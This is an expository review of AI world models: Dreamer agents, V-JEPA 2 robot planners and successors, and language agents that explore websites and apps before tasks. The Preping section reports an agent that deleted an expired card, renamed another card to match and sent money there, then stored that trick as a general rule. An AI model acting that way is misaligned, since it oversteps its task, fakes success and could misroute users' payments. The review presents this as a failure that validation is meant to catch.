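Dreamer became much better known than Plan2Explore, but it mostly learns its model and its task together. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3, and appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. DreamerV3 trains three networks together while it acts. The world model predicts rewards as well as latent states, a critic estimates the long-term value of each state, and an actor chooses actions. The actor is trained on rollouts of about 16 steps. The critic estimates the rewards after those steps, which matter because the discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps.

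DreamerV3's main achievement was to work with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, robot control and three-dimensional mazes. This required several techniques for handling quantities of very different sizes. For example, the networks predict sign(x) ln(|x| + 1) instead of x, which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. The loss also ignores any gap between the encoder and the dynamics predictor smaller than 1.44 bits, so that the latent state is not pushed to become simpler and can keep fine details. Earlier versions needed a different setting for this loss in visually complex environments than in games where a few pixels decide the outcome.

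DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum. A player must obtain a series of 12 items in a randomly generated world, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. The agents had an easier task than human players because they could craft items with a single command and break blocks more easily.

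DreamerV3 trained a separate agent, with its own world model, from scratch on each of the 150 tasks. The results show that one algorithm can learn many different tasks, but they don't test whether one world model can cover them. Hafner and colleagues list a single model for many domains as future work.

One experiment by Hafner and colleagues does support learning the model first. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the latent state. Stopping the reconstruction hurt performance far more. The latent state therefore depends mostly on a signal that needs no task, and they suggest that future versions could learn it in advance from data without rewards. But the agents in this experiment were still pursuing rewards when they gathered their data. As the cheetah test showed, an agent that gathers data while pursuing one task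 may learn little that helps with others.

A newer method outperforms DreamerV3 on at least one benchmark. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports that its agent earned 69.7% of the maximum reward on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recorded play

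*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) again separated the model from the task. Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid players recorded with their mouse and keyboard actions. It never acts in the game during training. Its 2-billion-parameter model first learns to predict the video from the actions, without rewards. The researchers then add 20 tasks, with rewards taken from events logged in the recordings, and train the agent to predict rewards and imitate the players. In the last phase, the model's weights stay fixed while the policy improves in imagination. An extra loss term keeps the policy close to what the players did, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors.

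Two design choices keep the tasks from distorting the model. The policy and the reward predictor can use information about the current task, but the model predicts future frames only from what has happened and the actions. During the second phase, the policy imitates only clips in which players accomplish a task, while the model also continues to train on ordinary recordings, because training mainly on successes would make it predict success too often.

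Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in about seven of 1,000 one-hour games (0.7%). It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of games. An imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more data, did so in 11%. The diamond rate cannot be compared directly with DreamerV3's because Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse and keyboard for everything and could not practise in the game. Dreamer 4 also required at least 256 specialized processors, compared with one for DreamerV3.

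In other tests, of the model on its own, people tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall, by playing inside the model instead of the game. They succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill the scene with structures the player had not built. The model also needed few recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% of the improvement that all the actions would have brought on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. This matters because video without recorded actions is plentiful. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

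Dreamer 4 does not explore, so people have to give it experience that is varied enough. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that world models can fail at new goals when that experience is too narrow. In one test, a world model learns from recordings of an expert pushing a block to a target. Whenever the expert is far from the block, it moves towards the block. The model can therefore predict the next image without taking the action into account, and it does poorly when the new goal is to avoid the block. This goal involves familiar positions and movements, but in new combinations. Several kinds of world model failed in this way across four environments, some even when they received exact positions instead of images, so poor vision was not the only cause. *AnyGoal* did not test a Dreamer agent, and Minecraft players do many different things, but the same problem could affect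 any combination of position and movement that the players avoided. An agent like Plan2Explore can collect the missing experience itself.

There is no Dreamer 5 so far. Hafner left Google DeepMind to run Embo, a robotics company, and in late November 2026 still listed Dreamer 4 as the latest version. Other researchers have continued the work. *Dreamer-MC* is an open reproduction of Dreamer 4's design, and *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses memory in DreamerV3 and two of its relatives.

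### Does a general model waste its capacity?

The main criticism of these agents is that a model trained to predict everything uses much of its capacity on details that no task needs. Suppose a ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in an image and blowing leaves cover half of them. The leaves then contribute 512 times as many pixels to the reconstruction loss as the ball, even if the agent's job is to catch the ball. Yann LeCun has argued that reconstruction is never the right objective. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* replies that perfect images should not be the goal, but that reconstruction quality is a good way to check what information a latent state has kept.

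Part of this criticism applies only to predicting pixels, which an agent can avoid without knowing its tasks. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes Dreamer-CDP, which predicts the next internal representation instead of the next image. It matched a Dreamer agent with reconstruction on Crafter, a game inspired by Minecraft, where earlier attempts without reconstruction had fallen short. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, replaces reconstruction with an objective that trains latent states to carry information about future observations. If such results hold up elsewhere, they weaken the case for predicting pixels without weakening the case for learning a model before the tasks arrive.

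A stricter approach is to keep only what matters for control. *TaskSense* (2026) filters each image before the model encodes it, and checks the filter partly by whether the remaining image reveals the agent's last action. That check needs no reward, and it would remove the leaves. On its own, it would also remove a traffic light, which the agent cannot influence but must obey.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument for task-specific models. Its agent, MIST-WM, builds on DreamerV3 and learns a mask over the latent state for each task. The objective requires the masked state to predict the task's rewards and penalizes every dimension that the mask lets through. The policy uses only the masked state. MIST-WM did better than DreamerV3 on most of the robot and movement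 tasks in the comparison. After learning tasks that included unlocking a door and opening a drawer, it could learn to open a door and close a drawer with relatively little practice. Removing the mask hurt performance on new tasks more than removing any other part of the objective.

The mask can also leave out too much. In a cube-stacking task, the selected dimensions captured the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper, but not whether the gripper was open or closed, which surely matters for picking up a cube. Learning a mask also requires a reward, so this part of the model cannot be learned until the task is given.

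MIST-WM is closer to a general model than it first appears. It carries its encoder over from one task to the next, adds dimensions when a new task requires them, and explores each new environment to find out what varies there. The knowledge it keeps is therefore broader than any single task's mask. When Feng and colleagues replaced their exploration method, they also found that data from a general curiosity method sometimes transferred better to new tasks than data from a method that learns distinct skills. They attribute this to the curiosity data's broader coverage. An agent could therefore explore widely and keep a general model, then select the relevant part when a task arrives. This would make each task easier to learn, but the agent would still have to train and store the whole model.

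## V-JEPA 2: robots that plan with a model learned from video

Plan2Explore gathered its experience in a simulator, where 3.5 million steps required only computing time. A real robot arm making four movements a second would have to run nonstop for ten days to take as many. But a huge amount of video of people handling objects already exists. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot planner from Meta trained almost entirely on such video, with a small amount of robot data at the end.

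### A million hours of video, then 62 hours of robots

The first stage of V-JEPA 2's training uses more than 1 million hours of internet video. Software cuts each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, two frames long, and removes some of them. An encoder with up to 1 billion parameters turns the remaining blocks into features, which are lists of numbers describing what each block contains. A second network, the predictor, estimates the features of the missing blocks. This stage uses no labels, rewards or actions.

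In the second stage, the encoder's weights stay fixed, and a new predictor with 300 million parameters learns what a robot's actions do. It trains on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection that shows people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. That is about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. Four times a second, each recording gives an image and seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for its gripper. An action is the change in those numbers from one moment to the next. The predictor learns to output the features of the next image from the current features and an action. Training also penalizes its errors two steps ahead, when it uses its own first prediction as input.

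The recordings include failed attempts, and the predictor receives no information about the operator's goal, so it learns the arm's dynamics independently of any task. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

V-JEPA 2-AC keeps only the encoder from the first stage, so everything it has learned about the effects of a robot's actions comes from the 62 hours of robot data. The encoder had already learned to represent scenes well from internet video, which is presumably why so little robot data was enough.

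### Features instead of pixels

A model that predicts pixels uses capacity on details such as blowing leaves, and it can also blur them. As with the randomly lit lamp, predicting the average outcome minimises the expected squared error, so a leaf that might blow left or right appears faintly in both places. Video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible outcome, but they still have to draw the leaf. V-JEPA 2 predicts features, which can record that there is a tree without recording where each leaf is. Assran and colleagues argue that training in feature space emphasises the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, over details like the position of each blade of grass.

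Dreamer's decoder guards against a latent state that never changes. V-JEPA 2 has no decoder, so its encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same features, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's. It also does not let training adjust the targets directly. The method works in practice, although little theory explains why. Collapse cannot happen in the second stage, because the encoder is fixed and therefore produces fixed targets.

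V-JEPA 2-AC represents each image as a 16-by-16 grid of features, with 1,408 numbers per cell. That is about 360,000 numbers, compared with about 197,000 in the image itself, so any advantage of using features must come from what they describe rather than from their size.

### How the robot chooses a move

V-JEPA 2-AC plans by rollout, with a photograph as the goal. In the tests for which Assran and colleagues report timings, one planning step went like this:

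1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal photograph into features.
2. The planner samples 800 candidate actions at random, at first centred on not moving. No action can move the hand more than about 13 cm, because larger movements are rare in the training data.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the features of the image that should follow.
4. The planner scores each candidate by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted features and the goal's features. A lower score is better.
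5. It shifts the centre and spread of its sampling towards the best candidates and samples again. After ten rounds, it settles on the average of the final distribution.
6. The robot makes that move, takes a new image and starts again.

The prediction doesn't have to be exact. In one example, the hand needed to move 10 cm in one direction. The score was lowest for a move of about 5 cm, so the model had the direction right but the distance wrong by half. Replanning from the new image corrects that kind of error, though this takes an extra move or two. In each of three reaching tests, the hand came within 4 cm of its goal.

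Each candidate here is a single action, so the planner always picks the move that makes the next image look most like the goal. This works for reaching but would fail for moving a cup across a table, because the quickest way to approach the look of a photograph with the hand and cup on the far side is to move the hand there without the cup. For pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues therefore outlined the plan in effect themselves, by supplying three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot spent four steps on the first, ten on the second and four on the third.

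### Tests in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid data. Each arm had a single uncalibrated camera. They used the same weights for every task in both laboratories, without further training.

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems. Octo, a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, had learned from over a million robot recordings before further training on all of Droid, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000 recordings. Cosmos is a video generator from NVIDIA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained Cosmos further on Droid and planned with it in the same way as with V-JEPA 2-AC, but only in the second laboratory. The table gives success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

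| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

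There were few trials, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The robot also succeeded at placing a box more often than at grasping one, which is odd because placing a box requires grasping it first. The set-ups or the scoring may have differed, or chance may have played a part. Still, the advantage over Octo with cups is too large and consistent to dismiss.

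On the same graphics card, planning took 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos. Planning an 18-step pick-and-place task would therefore take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) understates this advantage by comparing only the planning times, which differ 15-fold.

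This comparison doesn't settle whether features are better than pixels. Cosmos has more than 20 times as many parameters as the predictor it was compared with, and planning with it involved a less thorough search, with only 80 candidates per round. No one had reported using Cosmos for robot control before, so a team that specialized in it might get better results. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study that provides more direct evidence. The study examined the latent states of several video models and found that training on prediction, rather than reconstruction, made those states informative about actions.

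V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to camera position. The predictor must infer from the image alone which way "5 cm forward" is, and the base of the robot is often out of the frame. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all their experiments. Longer plans are difficult because errors accumulate and the search grows exponentially. With ten options per step, there are 10 billion ten-step plans. The need for photographs of the goal is also a practical problem, because somebody must usually arrange the finished scene before the robot can be asked to produce it.

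### Futures that look right but do not follow from the action

Zhu warns that models trained on video alone may predict what usually happens but not the effect of an unusual action, and this applies to robots too. A video generator trained mostly on videos of grippers lifting cups may show a successful grasp even when the commands would miss the cup by 3 cm. A planner that relied on that video would choose a move that fails.

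*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction with three levels of capability. A plausible model keeps the scene coherent over time. A controllable model also predicts how the future changes when the action changes. An actionable model improves what the agent does. Realistic predictions alone don't show that a model is controllable. One test is to start from one image, feed in several different actions and compare each prediction with what really follows. Yann LeCun, who proposed the architecture behind V-JEPA 2 and left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, includes control in his definition of a world model. He sees it as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions," according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

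V-JEPA 2 shows the gap between the levels. After the first stage alone, Assran and colleagues used it to predict what a cook in a video would do one second later, adding a small network trained on labelled clips to turn its output into a named action. If the video showed a sink, for example, the system might predict that the cook would wash the sink. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Knowing what people tend to do is useful, but a robot cannot plan with it until the second stage connects predictions to the robot's own movements.

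### Remembering what is out of view

V-JEPA 2-AC keeps its knowledge of dynamics from one task to the next, but it does not build up a record of the room. An arm working at a table in view of the camera has little need for such a record, while a robot that moves around a house needs one to keep track of rooms it can't currently see.

Most video generators predict the next frames from the last few, so anything that leaves the picture soon stops affecting the prediction. When the camera turns back, the generator invents something new. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a user can walk around in. Genie 2, from late 2024, lost track of places about 10 seconds after they went out of view, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Genie 3 creates a world from a text prompt at 24 frames a second and keeps it consistent for several minutes.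 NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* adds that users can change the world with further prompts. However, Genie 3's visual memory reaches back only about a minute, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025), and it offers only a limited range of actions. A minute contains 1,440 frames, which the model must consult several times a second as the user moves.

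Instead of looking back through more frames, *Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a video generator a three-dimensional grid as its memory. The generator produces a depth as well as a colour for every pixel. The system uses the depth and the camera's position to calculate where each pixel belongs in the room, then stores features from an image encoder in that cell of the grid. When the agent moves, the generator uses the grid to produce the next frames. The features of a painting stay in the grid after it leaves the camera's view, however many frames have passed.

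Zhou and colleagues trained the system on about 50,000 walks through some 1,000 simulated buildings. To test its memory, they had the agent turn away from a place and turn back, then measured how similar the two views were. The score was 81.7 with the map, 69.4 with a set of stored past images instead, and 63.4 with no memory.

The map had a much smaller effect on planning. In one test, an existing navigation policy proposed 16 routes, and the world model chose the one whose final image looked most like the goal. The similarity between the place the agent reached and its goal was 70.8 with the map and 68.7 without it, compared with 36.8 for the navigation policy alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a world model to choose the route, with or without the map. Each prediction covered only eight frames, so the agent had little need to remember places it had seen long before.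 Longer journeys would test the map more fairly.

The map can also be consistent but wrong. The system adds generated frames to it, so a sofa generated in an unseen room will still be there on the next visit, even if the real room has none. The map also doesn't change by itself. Milk left on a hot stove stays as it was last seen, although a cook would expect it to boil over. Zhou and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest adding a model of how the stored scene changes. An agent in a house needs both a lasting record of where things are and lasting knowledge of how they behave.

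### Bigger and smaller successors

Later work has loosened several of the planner's original limits. The most direct successor is *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Meta. It keeps the two-stage design, with a newer fixed encoder, and scales up the second stage. Its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,692 hours of robot activity on 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as many hours as V-JEPA 2-AC. The planner receives one photograph of the final scene and no intermediate ones.

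On a real Franka arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and completed pick-and-place tasks in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of pick-and-place trials with a cup, but it was given two extra photographs to help. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions. It succeeded at 53% of pick-and-place tasks but none of the lifting tasks, perhaps because the word "lift" is rare in its training data. The largest model plans toward a photograph, so the wording of a request doesn't affect it. The comparison with π0.5 is only rough because the two systems differ in training and in how they receive goals.

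The effect of scale is clearer in the simulated tests. Models needed about 10^20 training operations to move the hand to a position, and between 10^21 and 10^22 to go around an obstacle. None could push an object towards a target until about 10^22. Smaller models got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle, which blocked every direct move towards the goal. But when models were trained on two-step predictions, small ones often beat large ones at the obstacle task. Performance rose steadily with computation only after Zholus and colleagues extended the final phase of training to ten-step predictions at higher resolution.

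More computation may soon stop helping. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the prediction errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it accurately forecast the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The same curve suggests that the models have already learned nearly all they can from the current data, so further progress will probably require more varied recordings. Predictors improved reliably with scale when built on V-JEPA 2.1's encoder, but not when built on V-JEPA 2's original one. Planning now takes several seconds even with the largest model, though this uses multiple graphics processors in parallel.

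LeWorldModel goes in the opposite direction. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor together, from scratch, in a few hours on one graphics processor. The two have 15 million parameters between them. The training loss has only two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · R(Z)

The first term is the error in the predicted features, ẑ. The second, R, prevents collapse, in which every image gets the same features. It projects the features of a batch of images onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes any departure from a bell curve along each one. Under collapse, the values would all fall at a single point, and the penalty would be large. R replaces the slow-moving copy that V-JEPA 2 needs and leaves only λ to tune.

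LeWorldModel represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens than DINO-WM, an earlier model built on a large pretrained encoder, and plans up to 48 times faster. It was competitive with DINO-WM on tasks such as pushing a block and moving a cube. All of these tasks were simulated, and the training recordings must already cover the environment's dynamics. Because LeWorldModel is trained from scratch on these recordings, it lacks V-JEPA 2's pretraining on a million hours of video to help it in an unfamiliar room.

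Both successors still begin each search with random actions. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a policy alongside the world model, so the policy can act directly or propose actions for the model to score. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) also trains a predictor and a policy together, using fixed V-JEPA features.

Companies that build robots have mostly chosen video generators. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes "world action models", which predict how a scene will develop and what the robot should do. NVIDIA, which sells the technology, reports that these models adapt to new robot bodies with fewer demonstrations than policies built on vision-language models. In November 2026 Runway, a video-generation company, released the weights of Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model of this type. Its launch partners make a legged humanoid for heavy loads, an industrial arm and a two-armed packing station for warehouses, according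 to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026). World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes another use for generated worlds, turning one physical task into many simulated ones in which developers can train a robot's policy and look for failures before they try it on hardware.

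## Language agents that explore a website or app before the first task

A language agent starts out knowing a lot about websites in general, but not how a particular website behaves. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent booking a flight on a travel site it has never seen. The agent clicks "Go", expecting a list of flights, but the site opens a window for choosing a date. The agent fails because its plan has no step for this.

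Not knowing what a button does is a harder problem for an agent than not recognizing its label. An agent that looks for "Search" when the site calls the button "Go" can fix the mistake by reading the page more carefully, but someone has to click the button to find out what it does. In pre-task exploration, the agent clicks it before any user has given it a task on the site.

### Turning clicks into written rules

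Chen and colleagues call their method dynamics grounding. It has five steps:

1. A language model invents ten personas for the website. One for the travel site might be a first-time user who wants to see what happens if she searches for a flight without choosing a date.
2. An agent plays each persona for up to 30 actions. It can see the rules collected so far, and its instructions favour actions that it hasn't tried.
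3. After each action, a language model compares the page before and after, and writes a rule with three parts: the starting state, the action and the change. For example, clicking "Go" on the main page opens a calendar.
4. A second model deletes rules that are repetitive or obvious.
5. The remaining rules go into the agent's context, which is the text that its language model reads before choosing an action, for every later task on that site.

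Exploration produced 334 rules for each of five websites, and the filter kept between 18 and 53 per site. One deleted rule was that clicking a "Country of Manufacture" menu opens a list of countries. Exploring a site took about 7 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), or about 39,000 for each task on a site with 180 tasks.

The main test was WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on working imitations of common websites. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two OpenAI models completed with and without the rules.

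| Website | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with rules | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 48 | 45 | 9 | 18 |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31 | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Shop | 187 | 37 | 33 | 18 | 26 |
| Reddit | 106 | 29 | 42 | 8 | 14 |
| Map | 109 | 28 | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 12 |
| Reported average | 812 | 30 | 35 | 12 | 18 |

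The most striking result, a rise from 2% to 23% on tasks that involve several sites, amounts to only about ten more completed tasks. The 2% baseline is also suspiciously low, since GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, completed 12% of the same tasks without any rules.

The reported average for GPT-4.1 also looks too favourable. Weighting each site by its number of tasks gives 33.8% without the rules and 34.6% with them, a gain of about seven tasks in 812. The same calculation reproduces the reported averages for GPT-4o mini, so its six-point gain is better evidence that the method works. With the rules, GPT-4.1 did worse on the three largest sites. Chen and colleagues suggest that on simpler sites the rules mostly repeat what the model already expects, while the longer context distracts it.

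GPT-4.1 gained more on BFCLv3, a benchmark in which agents call software functions, such as those of a file system or a travel service. Its success rate rose from 55.5% to 64.0%. It reached 61.0% with the unfiltered rules, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the filter.

Chen and colleagues also compared dynamics grounding with an agent that uses a separately trained world model. This model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on attempts at 870 invented tasks to predict the next page. It raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on WebArena from 12% to 13.5%, while dynamics grounding, using written rules from 50 exploratory runs, raised it to 18%. Simulating actions with the world model also took about 140 seconds per step.

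In that comparison, the stronger GPT-4.1 had explored and written the rules. But GPT-4o mini reached 19% when it did both itself, so the benefit didn't come from a better model's knowledge.

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes an agent that maps each site by clicking through it according to fixed rules, without a language model choosing the clicks. The map records the site's pages and the contents of its menus, and the agent samples only one item from any list of similar items. On a 165-task subset of WebArena, the agent completed 58.8% of tasks with the map and 51.2% without it.

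The two studies found benefits on different sites. The site map helped most on the shop and made no difference on Reddit, whereas the written rules helped GPT-4.1 most on Reddit and hurt it on the shop. Chance may explain some of this, since the subset has only 21 Reddit tasks. But a site map records where things are, while the rules describe what happens after a click, and the two agents may have lacked different knowledge to begin with.

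### Preping: deciding what to practise and what to store

Personas give an agent a reason to try several actions in a row, but dynamics grounding does not check whether the persona's aim was possible. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that check. Its agent practises on tasks it invents, using the same language model in three roles.

- **The proposer** invents tasks. It reads the documentation, a history of earlier practice that shows which tools have had too little attention, and a list of facts found so far, such as which files and accounts exist.
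- **The solver** attempts each task in the environment.
- **The validator** reads the attempt and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the task was feasible and one for whether the solver completed it.

Only feasible tasks can add to the memory the agent uses later. A failed attempt at a feasible task can still contribute a lesson about what to avoid. Infeasible tasks go only into the proposer's history, so that the proposer stops generating similar ones. In the main tests, the agent practised on 100 tasks.

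Choi and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps for payments, music and email, on four categories of BFCL v3, and on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers. All the agents in the table ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The first five built their memory without access to real tasks.

| Source of the memory | AppWorld | BFCL v3 | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
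| Documentation only | 54.7 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
| Random exploration | 54.7 | 46.1 | 33.1 |
| Exploration that favours untried tools | 55.6 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| Preping | 70.2 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| ACE-Online, which learns from users' tasks | 71.3 | 51.6 | 41.2 |

On AppWorld, free exploration was hardly better than reading the documentation, even when the agent favoured tools it hadn't tried. An agent that explores without an aim learns what single functions do, but most AppWorld tasks need several functions in the right order. Preping nearly matched ACE-Online on AppWorld, although ACE-Online builds its memory from real tasks as users bring them. On BFCL v3, random exploration alone did help, raising the score by 12 points.

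The ablations show how much performance depends on what the agent stores. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the agent completed 69.6% without memory, but only 47.8% when it practised on invented tasks and stored lessons from all of them. Adding the validator raised this to 78.2%. The agent had practised with about the same range of tools in both cases, so the drop came from the stored lessons rather than from narrow practice.

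In one example, the invented task was to move $100 from a Venmo balance to a Wells Fargo card, but the card had expired. The solver deleted it, renamed a different card "Wells Fargo" and sent the money there. Without a validator, the agent then stored a general rule that if the user names an invalid resource, it should delete that resource if possible and rename a valid one to match. If a user later asked for a payment to a particular card, the agent might send the money to a different one.

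The damage from practicing on unfiltered tasks depends on how often the agent invents impossible ones. On BFCL v3, the validator rejected only 9% of the tasks from a basic proposer, and unfiltered practice still raised success on the standard category from 43.7% to 59.5%. On AppWorld, the validator rejected 26%.

What the agent practises also matters, though less. Giving the proposer only its history pushed it towards unfamiliar tools and raised the number used on AppWorld from 69 to 82, but a third of its tasks were infeasible. Giving it only the list of known facts lowered the infeasible share to 5%, but only 42 tools were used. With both, 87 tools were used, 16% of the proposed tasks were infeasible, and the agent completed 83.7% of the standard tasks.

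The validator is a language model and makes mistakes. Choi and colleagues asked people to judge 100 attempts and found that about 8% of the tasks the validator accepted were infeasible. It also rejected 11% of the feasible tasks.

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different safeguard, requiring repeated evidence before agents share a lesson. It scores each lesson by a cautious estimate of how often it holds. At 95% confidence, a lesson with no evidence against it scores 0.27 after one supporting episode and 0.92 after 30. This would hold back a lesson from a single lucky attempt, but it might not stop the card-renaming rule, because that trick would appear to work every time.

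Preparation helps most at the start. Over the first ten tasks in AppWorld, ACE-Online completed 74.4% and Preping 79.4%. An agent that started with Preping's memory and kept learning from users' tasks completed 82.2%. All the AppWorld tests cost about $10 with Preping, including its practice, and $29 with ACE-Online, whose memory updates keep adding to the cost. The size of the gain depends on the model. With GPT-5.1, Preping raised success on the standard AppWorld tasks only from 52.4% to 57.7%.

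### Training agents to explore

These methods use language models without further training, and many models explore badly. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave agents 100 steps in three text-based simulations (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task except to learn as much as possible. They measured coverage, meaning what share of a list of places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Each agent then summarized its findings, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to complete tasks using the summary.

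| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Poor exploration was worse than none because a thin or misleading summary distracted the agent that read it. Ordinary training on tasks also made agents explore less of their environment. In one bedroom, an agent trained only on tasks stopped exploring after one step and wrote a summary full of generalities.

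Ye and colleagues then trained agents on one exploration episode for every five task episodes, rewarding the exploration episodes for coverage. In the same bedroom, an agent trained this way took 49 steps and discovered that it could carry only one object at a time and had to hold an object to examine it. Averaged over the three simulations, Qwen3-4B completed 73.9% of tasks after training on tasks alone and 77.2% after the mixed training. Exploring before the task raised the score of the model with mixed training to 79.5%, but slightly lowered the score of the model trained on tasks alone.

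More than half of the improvement therefore appeared without any exploration before the task. The training seems to have changed how agents respond to surprises. Among failed attempts, the agent trained only on tasks never recovered from an error, while the other agent recovered about 20% of the time.

The method needs a list of everything there is to discover, which Ye and colleagues took from the simulators' internal data. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary website. The method may also matter less for the strongest models, since Claude Opus 4.5 covered most of each environment with only a prompt.

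### A world model or only advice?

A world model makes predictions, such as "Clicking 'Go' opens a calendar", whose truth doesn't depend on the agent's task. Advice, such as "Choose a date before clicking 'Go'", recommends an action for a purpose.

By this standard, the rules from dynamics grounding are part of a world model. Each rule pairs a state and an action with a result, so it is one entry in the transition function, with the probability rounded to 1. But 50 rules cover very little of a website. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rules helped the agent complete tasks, not whether they helped it predict the next page, so good advice could have produced the same improvement.

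Preping's memory is mostly advice, in the form of strategies, pitfalls and pieces of code. Advice can be wrong even when it is based on true facts. In the card example, the agent correctly observed that Venmo refuses expired cards and lets users rename cards. Storing those facts would have been harmless, but the agent drew a mistaken recommendation from them. An agent that stores only the facts can decide afresh what to do about an expired card, but it has to work out each procedure again, and on AppWorld most of the benefit seems to come from the procedures.

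Some designs store facts about an environment separately from skills. *MemCo* keeps facts about one environment, such as where the kettle is, apart from procedures that also work in other environments, such as filling a kettle before heating it. *MemWM* (2026) uses a "world memory" of facts and transition rules to predict the next state, and a separate store of skills to choose actions.

A language model can also use text to predict the result of an action. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the model receives written rules, similar past transitions and a proposed action, and predicts the next observation. An agent can use these predictions to plan by rollout.

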